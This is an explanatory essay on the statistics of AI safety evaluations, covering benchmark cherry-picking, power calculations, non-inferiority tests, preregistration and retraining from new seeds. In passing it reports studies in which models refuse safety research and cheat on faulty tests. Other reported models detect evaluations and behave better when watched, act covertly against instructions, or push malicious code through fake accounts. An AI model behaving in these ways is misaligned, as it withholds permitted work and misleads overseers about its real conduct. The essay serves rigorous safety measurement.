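| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 12% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 67% |

On AgentHarm, the 95% interval is 1% to 13% for GPT-5.4 and 60% to 84% for Grok. On AgentDojo, it is 98% to 100% for GPT-5.4 and 34% to 46% for Grok. Sampling error can't explain a reversal that large. GPT-5.4 also judged the AgentHarm answers, but favoring its own wouldn't explain why Claude Opus 4.6 did nearly as well.

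### How either method can win

Suppose models trained with method A behaved like GPT-5.4 on these tests, and models trained with method B behaved like Grok. A team promoting A could publish the AgentHarm result, while a team promoting B could publish the AgentDojo result. Both results would have tiny P values and would replicate.

Both differences are real, so this is not the same as picking the luckiest of several comparisons. Bonferroni's and Holm's corrections protect against differences that arise by chance, and both of these differences would remain significant after correction.

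The 11 models form 55 pairs, and in 46 of them each model beats the other on at least one of the four benchmarks, according to the published scores. Many of those gaps are small enough to be noise, but a developer who wants to show that its model beats another has a good chance of finding a benchmark on which it does.

A result that holds throughout one benchmark doesn't help much either. AgentDojo has five simulated workspaces, and the models ranked in much the same order in four of them, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.92. A paper that reported these four separately would seem to have confirmed its finding three times, but all four tests would be about prompt injection. The team can defend a claim that A's models are better at refusing harmful tasks, but to call them safer overall, it would have to say how much each kind of harm counts.

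### Safe because it refuses

A model that refuses every request has a harm rate of zero. Of the 40 benchmarks in the catalog, 24 measure only safety, so this model could get a perfect score on many of them. Another 12 report safety and usefulness separately, three combine them in one score, and one measures needless refusals.

A's 4-point advantage over B could hide an increase in refusals of harmless requests. Suppose B refuses 2% of harmless requests and A refuses 5%. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, then over a million requests A gives 40 fewer harmful responses than B but refuses about 30,000 more harmless requests, or 750 for each harmful response prevented. That trade might be worthwhile if the harm is help with a weapon but not if it is a rude joke, and the p-value would be 0.020 in both cases.

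Refusals can also make a finding of no harm hard to interpret. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models often refused to do safety-relevant research, which left fewer tasks they could have sabotaged. An agent may also look safe because it isn't skilled enough to complete the harmful task. Li and colleagues recommend comparing models' safety at equal levels of usefulness, which deals with both problems.

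### When the authors want a large P value

The selection described so far favors small P values, but a developer checking an update usually hopes for a large one. Greenland and colleagues point out that a P value may be large because someone selected it for being large.

Suppose an update really has raised the harm rate from 6% to 10%. One test with 500 prompts per model has a power of 65%, so it misses the increase 35% of the time. If the developer runs five independent tests and publishes the one with the largest P value, the chance that the published result is nonsignificant is

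1 − 0.65⁵ = 88%.

Tests that share prompts or responses would raise the chance by less. But a developer could report "no significant increase" without hiding anything, because a single test with 100 prompts per model would miss the same increase about 82% of the time. A reader who sees only that phrase can't tell whether the test was large enough to reliably detect an increase.

### Halving a harm rate of 1%

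The problem gets worse as harm becomes rarer. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated how well eight evaluation suites could detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security-testing company that could have a commercial interest in showing that standard benchmarks aren't enough, but the calculation is easy to check.

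For two models that each answer n prompts, the standard error of the difference is

√((0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995)/n).

In a one-sided test at the 5% level, an observed difference is significant if it is at least 1.645 standard errors. With 520 prompts per model, the number in AdvBench, the true difference of 0.5 points is 0.93 standard errors, so the test has about a 24% chance of detecting it.

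| Suite | Prompts | Power in Kaur's simulation | Power from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 16% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 20% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 24% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% | 59% |

The formula is approximate because the expected numbers of harmful responses are small, about five for one AdvBench model and two or three for the other. It agrees well enough with the simulation.

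The suites at the two ends of the range don't measure harmful responses. XSTest's 250 safe prompts test for needless refusals, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice exam, as Kaur acknowledges. HarmBench and AdvBench are more relevant, and a team using either would miss a real halving of harmful responses about four times in five.

To reach 80% power, we need

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995)/0.005²,

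which is about 3,680 prompts per model. A two-sided test needs about 4,670. Both figures match Kaur's. They assume that the two models fail independently, so giving both models the same prompts could lower them. In the best case, every prompt that defeats the safer model also defeats the other one, and about 1,340 prompts would be enough for a one-sided test. That is still more than twice the size of AdvBench.

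### No harmful responses in 520

A safety-trained model may give no harmful responses at all. If its true harm rate is p and the prompts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)⁵²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/520) = 0.57%.

When a model gives no harmful responses to n test prompts, statisticians often use 3/n to approximate the 95% upper confidence limit on its true harm rate, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A perfect score on 520 prompts is therefore compatible with a true harm rate of up to about one in 174. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce about 5,700 harmful responses.

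The bound also assumes that the prompts are independent and that the judge catches every harmful response. If the 520 prompts were 52 requests in ten wordings each, and all ten wordings always got the same verdict, the bound would be 5.6%. If the judge caught only half of the harmful responses, the 0.57% bound would apply only to those it caught, and the true rate of harmful responses could be as high as twice that.

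Kaur gives an example of an ambiguous count from Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2, an older model. Anthropic tested 328 prompts and found four on which the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't publish how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Users receive single responses, so readers can't calculate users' risk from this count.

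Kaur doesn't conclude that clean results are worthless. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model's harm rate is 1% or 0.5%. A run of 520 prompts with no harmful responses is about 14 times as probable at 0.5%, so it is strong evidence for the lower rate. If the candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result is only 1.3 times as probable at the lower rate. A tester would need about 30,000 prompts to keep the chance of a clean run below 5% for a model that fails once in 10,000 prompts.

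A better attack can help more than a longer list of prompts. If an expert campaign would extract harmful behavior from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, its failure on a particular model lowers the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. If it would instead succeed against 85% of acceptable models, its failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5. A high attack success rate therefore means little without the rate for an acceptable model. Kaur recommends testing the attack on a model known to have the dangerous behavior, and counting a whole campaign as one trial, because an expert who learns from each reply isn't making independent attempts.

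### Testing that harm did not rise

A developer who wants to show that an update did no harm can test that claim directly with a non-inferiority test. This test swaps the hypotheses, as Greenland recommends, so the developer starts by assuming the update raised the harm rate by at least some margin δ and needs evidence to reject that assumption.

Suppose the old model gives 30 harmful responses to 500 prompts and the updated one gives 32. The rates are 6.0% and 6.4%, and the usual test gives P = 0.79. That large value would tempt many developers to report no change. The standard error is 1.53 points, so the one-sided 95% upper limit for the increase is

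0.4 + 1.645 × 1.53 = 2.9 points.

With a margin of 3 points, the developer can reject the hypothesis of an increase that large (P = 0.04) and call the update non-inferior, but with a margin of 2 points it can't (P = 0.15). A developer who chose the margin after seeing the data could choose 3 points and pass the test.

An equivalence test checks whether the true difference lies between −δ and δ. It uses two one-sided tests, one for each limit, and both must reject their null hypotheses. This happens when the 90% interval fits inside the margin. Here the interval runs from −2.1 to 2.9 points, so the test shows equivalence with a margin of 3 points but not 2. Equivalence tests suit claims that two judges or two prompt sets are interchangeable. For a safety update, a non-inferiority test is usually enough, because there is no need to rule out that the new model is safer.

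The developer has to justify the margin by how much extra harm would be acceptable. An increase of two percentage points may be tolerable for mild insults, but it would triple the harm rate of a model that starts at 1%. The margin also has to account for repeated updates. If each of ten updates can raise the harm rate by up to 1 point over the previous model, all ten could pass their tests and leave the final model nearly 10 points worse than the original. Comparing each update with the original model avoids this.

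Smaller margins require many more prompts. If both true rates are 6%, the developer needs about 1,740 prompts per model for 80% power with a margin of 2 points, and about 7,000 with a margin of 1 point. A claim about training methods must also account for variation between training runs. If that variation has a standard deviation of 2.5 points and the developer has one run per method, the upper confidence limit will be at least 5.8 points above the estimated difference, however many prompts the developer uses.

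Poor measurement is a particular danger in non-inferiority tests because it makes models look more alike. If a judge makes the same mistakes on both models, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by the judge's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. A judge that catches 76% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones would turn a real increase of 4 percentage points in harmful responses into a measured increase of 2.4. This error makes an improvement harder to show but a non-inferiority test easier to pass, so a developer running a non-inferiority test should first show that it can detect a model known to be worse.

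### Models that recognize a test

Even a precise bound applies only to behavior under test conditions. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 queries from real users and found that benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still be close to real attacks. But the harm rate on one kind of prompt doesn't bound the rate on another kind unless the two rates are somehow related.

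A capable model can also behave differently because it suspects a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of the institute's pre-release test runs, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

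To see what this could do to the comparison of A and B, suppose that both methods produce models that give harmful responses to 12% of prompts when they don't suspect a test, and to 2% when they do. A's model suspects a test on 60% of the prompts and B's on 20%. The measured harm rates are

A: 0.4 × 12% + 0.6 × 2% = 6%
B: 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 2% = 10%.

These are the harm rates from the original example, with the same P value of 0.020. But the two models would be equally harmful to users whose requests didn't look like tests.

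There is some evidence that safety training can raise awareness in this way. *AI safety at the frontier*, a research digest, summarizes an experiment that trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models not to act covertly against their instructions. After training, o4-mini wrote that it might be in a test in 5.5% of cases, up from 0.9%. When the researchers removed such thoughts from the models' reasoning, covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, and when they inserted them, covert actions fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Awareness therefore affected behavior, but the awareness that models write down can't explain much of a large improvement. If it lowered the rate of covert actions by 11 points wherever it appeared, its presence in an extra 4.6% of cases would lower the overall rate by only about half a point. The effect could be larger if models often notice a test without writing it down.

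Awareness also varies between versions of a model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports a quick experiment that they call very tentative. When a line was added to a task saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The newer model cheated less in both conditions, but its advantage was 23 points without the line and 46 points with it, so a team that tested only with the line would see twice the improvement.

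Models can behave worse in safety tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, and the gap was largest for models that most often misjudged what the evaluation was testing. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, though this is weak evidence of no effect. Telling it the correct purpose of the test and telling it an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions. So a model's guess about what the testers want may matter more than whether it recognizes a test.

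XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and the UK institute over whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they recognized that they were being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic linked Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic published little about whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

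The standard error doesn't account for this gap, because it measures only how much results would vary if the same test were repeated with other prompts, responses or training runs. To estimate the gap, a team needs comparable decisions from real use, which OpenAI has begun to track. An outside team that trains a model for a paper usually has no users to provide them.

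## Fixing the analysis in advance and recording every run

Even if the safety team can't measure how its models behave in real use, it can show readers that it didn't choose its comparison to get a particular result. The usual way to do this is preregistration, in which researchers publish a dated record of their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before seeing any results.

Both sides of the dispute over thresholds recommend some form of this, for different reasons. Lakens argues that preregistration lets other people judge how capable a test was of proving a prediction wrong. Readers can compare the plan with the finished paper and look for choices that would have raised the false-positive rate. Rubin (2025) sets out this argument before criticizing it in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity*.

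Greenland and colleagues think selective reporting makes even the limited meaning of a P value false. They support enforced registration of clinical trials, along with open data and analysis code, and they want a full account of the analysis whatever statistical method the researchers used.

The two sides disagree when a team has logged everything it did but wrote no plan. Greenland could work with that log, because it shows every estimate and how the team reached it. A defender of error rates still couldn't calculate an error rate from it, because the rate also depends on what the team would have done with other data. *Preregistration*, a textbook chapter, makes the same point about corrections such as Bonferroni's. They must cover every analysis the researchers could have run, and people forget some of those analyses or never notice them.

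### What the plan has to fix

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists 31 choices that can change the result of an experiment on a language model. They include how long the model may reason, whether it keeps a memory between trials, and what happens to answers that a program can't read.

The last of these could change the result of comparing A and B. Suppose the judge returned no usable label for 15 of A's 500 responses. If the team counts them as harmless, A has 30 harmful responses against B's 50, and P is 0.020. If it excludes them, P is 0.028. If it counts them as harmful, A has 45 and P is 0.59. A team could defend any of these rules, so it should choose one before it knows which method benefits.

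Vaccaro also measured how far such choices can move a result by testing nine language models for anchoring, in which a number someone has just seen pulls their next estimate toward it. The 2,430 versions of the experiment varied the instructions, the questions and the treatment of outliers, among other things. On a scale where people usually score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below zero to above 1. A researcher could have picked three models from different companies and reported a consistent, humanlike bias. Some of that spread probably comes from real differences between models and questions rather than from arbitrary choices.

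Vaccaro's list is for experiments on finished models. A comparison of training methods must also fix how many models the team will train, from which seeds, and which checkpoint it will test. The safety team's plan could look like this:

| Item | What the team registers |
|---|---|
| Claim | On a named base model, A gives a lower average harm rate than B |
| Number of runs | Nine per method |
| Seeds | Taken from a public lottery draw after registration |
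| Checkpoint | The last one from every run |
| Prompts | 500 per run, from a pool the team has never tested on |
| Judge | One exact model version and its full instructions, with the method hidden |
| Primary metric | Share of prompts with a harmful response, one response each |
| Family of comparisons | One primary test, plus three named secondary tests with Holm's correction |
| Exclusions | Crashed runs restart from the same seed, and unlabeled responses count as harmful |
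| Stopping rule | One analysis, after all 18 runs |

The plan doesn't need a significance threshold. Vaccaro points out that researchers can register an estimate and its interval instead, which would suit Greenland.

Rubin's main objection concerns plans that allow departures. Suppose the team registers one judge but reserves the right to replace it if it "proves unreliable." If the methods are equal, A will win a single test by chance 2.5% of the time. If the team would replace the judge whenever A failed to win, and the two judges' results had a correlation of 0.8, the rate would be about 3.9%. The true rate lies between these two, depending on when the team would have replaced the judge. Rubin is right that nobody knows it, but the range is narrow when the plan permits one departure and could be wide when it permits ten.

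The team can avoid the problem by writing the exception as a rule. It might commit in advance to switching to a named second judge if the first agrees with human labels on fewer than 90% of 200 responses from an unrelated model. That check doesn't depend on whether A is scoring better, so it doesn't change the error rate. Vaccaro's template allows for staged plans like this.

### Models that anyone can query first

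Because its models are already finished, the team could run both on Monday, see that A did better, and register the comparison as a plan on Tuesday. This would be harder in a clinical trial, where nobody can see the outcome until the doctors have treated the patients.

In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) suggest committing to a model that doesn't exist yet. Researchers use current models to settle their prompts and analysis, then register both with a rule for which future models qualify. They run the registered analysis on the first qualifying model that comes out.

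Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks in which any effect they found would be false. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated. In the other, models judged which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories, though neither day was lower on average. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. A combination counted as a successful hack if the model called at least 3% of the reviews AI-generated, or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

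Most hacks failed on the next model to be released (17 of 23 for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries). Thomas and colleagues also registered a test of their own method. Seven hacks had worked on the last model before registration, but only one of them still worked on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model afterward.

Diary results could easily cross the cut-off by luck, since 100 coin tosses give at least 53 heads about 31% of the time. A one-sided test at the 5% level would have required 59%. In the published results, 24% of all usable diary results crossed the cut-off, and 27% of the hacks carried over. A combination that had worked once was therefore hardly more likely than any other to work again, which is what a confirmation should achieve. But more than a quarter of the false effects still passed, so committing to a future model does not remove the need for a strict test. For the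 reviews, 26% of the hacks carried over although only 12% of all results crossed the cut-off, so some of those prompts pushed more than one model toward the false answer.

The typical wait for a new model was about ten days. Waiting without committing would not help, because four of the six models released after registration could still be hacked by at least one of the 11 combinations.

A safety team could make the same kind of commitment about a base model. It would register both training procedures and promise to apply them to the first open model of a stated size that named developers release. Nobody could have searched for a lucky seed on that model. But if A's advantage disappeared, the team couldn't tell whether the earlier result had been luck or A works only on the older base model.

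### Retraining both methods from new seeds

Future training runs also provide unseen data, so the team can explore first, training as many models as it likes until it settles on a procedure for A. It then freezes both procedures, registers its plan, retrains both methods from new seeds, and tests the new models on unseen prompts. It reports these confirmation runs whatever the results.

To see why this works, write the harm rate of run i of method A as h + uᵢ. Here h is the method's average and uᵢ is the luck of that run, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Suppose B's average is also h, so the methods are equal. Picking the best of five seeds then gives A a spurious advantage of 2.9 points, as before. But a new run has its own luck, u₆, which is independent of the first five. So

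E[u₆ | u₁, …, u₅] = E[u₆] = 0,

and the expected difference between the new runs of A and B is h − h = 0. This would be just as true if the team had picked from 50 seeds.

Testing on new prompts alone would not be enough, because the chosen checkpoint would keep most of its advantage on them. Retraining with new seeds would remove any advantage that came from a lucky run, but if the prompts stayed the same, it would not remove the effect of any tuning of method A to those prompts. The benefit of a better learning rate carries over to the new runs because the learning rate is part of the procedure.

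Chang and colleagues, who also fixed their predictions before each experiment, used the same idea on a smaller scale. They wanted to know how well the prompts that broke one model worked on another. Some prompts would rank high on the first model only because of chance variation in its responses, so they picked the top tenth using half of that model's responses and scored those prompts on the other half.

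The team should plan for a smaller effect than it saw while exploring, because selecting the most promising result tends to exaggerate the effect. At 80% power, nine runs per method are enough to detect a 4-point difference, but a 2-point difference would take about 32. If the team registers the direction of the effect, it can use a one-sided test, which needs seven runs per method instead of nine for the 4-point difference. However, the team then can't claim that B is safer if the result goes the other way.

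### Seventeen registered experiments

Safety researchers can already preregister experiments on a large scale. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which it could pass only by cheating. Agents working alone rarely cheated, but 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat labeled as accepted cheated too.

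Before each experiment, Vaid committed a protocol to the project's repository. It fixed the design, sample size, primary outcome, comparisons and analysis code, and gave a range of predicted results for each hypothesis. Vaid chose the sample sizes by simulating the tests' power, and most experiments had 84 agents per condition. Vaid used Holm's procedure to correct for multiple comparisons within each experiment. To count cheats, Vaid used a program to flag suspicious code. Language models that weren't told which condition each submission came from then read every flagged submission and a random tenth of the others.

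The article discloses several changes. Only 78% of the program's flags in the first experiment were correct, so Vaid revised the program, and more than 99% were correct in the next six. The last experiment used a simpler outcome, as its protocol had specified. Vaid planned the pooled analysis after the experiments were finished but before fitting the first pooled model. He treats the separate registered tests as the confirmatory results. The protocols give dates and reasons for any amendments made during an experiment.

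Readers can't yet check most of this because Vaid will release the protocols with the published article. Until then, they have to rely on Vaid's account of them. Depositing the protocols with a public registry, even under an embargo, would have independently established their date. The count of agents also excludes pilot sessions, and the method section doesn't give the number of those sessions.

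The main effect is so large that selective analysis is unlikely to explain it, so the protocols matter more for the smaller effects, such as those of different warnings. These experiments also used finished models, which take far less computation to run again than to retrain. The 150 models that Chang and colleagues trained are better evidence about training comparisons. They show that researchers can both repeat training and make predictions in advance, at least for models with 1 billion parameters.

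### Cost, exploration and hidden pilots

Retraining is expensive, but the team needs to confirm only the comparison it wants to publish as a general claim. It can explore with single runs, smaller models or fewer prompts. If it can't afford even a few new runs of each method, it can still publish the narrower claim about its two checkpoints.

Some economists have made the opposite objection about experiments on finished models. They wrote that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of registering it. Vaccaro answers that cheap experiments need registration more, because price no longer discourages researchers from trying hundreds of versions. Publishing the code isn't enough, because it lets others repeat the final version but doesn't reveal the abandoned ones.

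Many important discoveries about models came from unplanned exploration, and a rigid plan could discourage it. Vaccaro answers that researchers may explore freely as long as they label the results as exploratory. An unexpected finding that later passes a registered test is also more convincing than one that researchers pretend to have predicted.

The hardest objection to registration is that it doesn't prove the team reported its pilots. Vaccaro's template includes a question about how many prompts and models the researchers tried beforehand, but Vaccaro concedes that dishonest people can lie. Unreported pilots matter much less if the team confirms the result with new seeds and prompts. The confirmation's error rate is the same whether the team ran two pilots or 200, because pilots can't affect the random variation in the new runs.

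The team could still hide a failed confirmation. If it secretly ran five confirmations and published the best, the chance of a false result in A's favor would rise from 2.5% to 12%. Thomas and colleagues discuss a similar trick, in which a researcher privately registers many plans and reveals only the successful one. One registry blocks nearly identical plans, and another makes every plan public after an embargo. The team could also take its seeds from a lottery draw on a stated date, so that only one set would be valid. An outside group could hold the prompts and release them only once.

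A run log helps with both pilots and confirmations. The training software should write an entry whenever a run starts, recording the time, code version, data, settings and seed. Each later test of a checkpoint should add the prompts, judge and harm rate. Crashed and abandoned runs should stay in the log. Someone could cheat by deleting entries, but an auditor could check for this by comparing the logged computing time with the bill. Even an imperfect log is useful, since access to code and logs helped Luo and colleagues' model detect selected results.

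Somebody also has to compare the paper with the plan. Maziarz's *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* cites research showing that about half of preregistered psychology experiments didn't report every registered hypothesis, and that researchers often depart from their plans without disclosing it. Maziarz thinks registration still makes selective analysis harder, but warns that researchers can "pre-hack" by registering the design most likely to give the answer they want. A developer who knows that A's models do well at refusing harmful tasks and badly at resisting hidden instructions could register only the first kind of test, and the P value would be valid even though the choice of benchmark was biased.

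### Three versions of the claim

The safety team began with 30 harmful responses from A's model and 50 from B's. If it trained one model with each method and planned this single comparison, it could fairly write:

> We trained one model with method A and one with method B, and tested both on 500 prompts. The judge labeled as harmful 6% of model A's responses and 10% of model B's, a difference of 4 percentage points (95% interval 0.6 to 7.4, P = 0.020). We assumed that the prompts were independent and that the judge's error rates were the same for both models. These results describe only the two checkpoints we tested, and we don't know how much either method's results vary between training runs.

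Now suppose the team's log shows that it trained five models with A and published the best. Their harm rates were 6.0%, 7.0%, 9.0%, 10.4% and 12.6%, an average of 9%. The lowest rate no longer represents the method, so the claim becomes:

> We trained five models with A and one with B. A's models had harm rates from 6% to 12.6%, with an average of 9%, and we selected the 6% model after seeing its result. B's model had a harm rate of 10%. If B's results vary as much as A's, the 95% interval for the difference between the methods runs from −7 to 9 percentage points, so these data don't show which method is safer.

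If the log had listed no other runs or analyses, the first version would need no correction and readers would have more reason to trust its P value, although its claim would still be about two checkpoints.

Finally, suppose the team carries out its registered plan, and the nine new runs average 6.8% for A and 9.8% for B, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points for each method. It could then write:

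> We registered one comparison, retrained each method from nine new seeds and tested every model on unseen prompts. A's average harm rate was 3 points lower than B's (95% interval 0.2 to 5.8, P = 0.04). On this base model, with this judge and this kind of prompt, training with A tends to produce a lower harm rate than B. We report every confirmation run and list the earlier runs in our log.

A defender of thresholds would want the plan to also name a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.05, they would accept the sentence about what A tends to do, but would have deleted it if P had been 0.06. Greenland would keep the same estimate and interval in either case, and would point out that the data fit an advantage of 0.2 points as well as one of 5.8.
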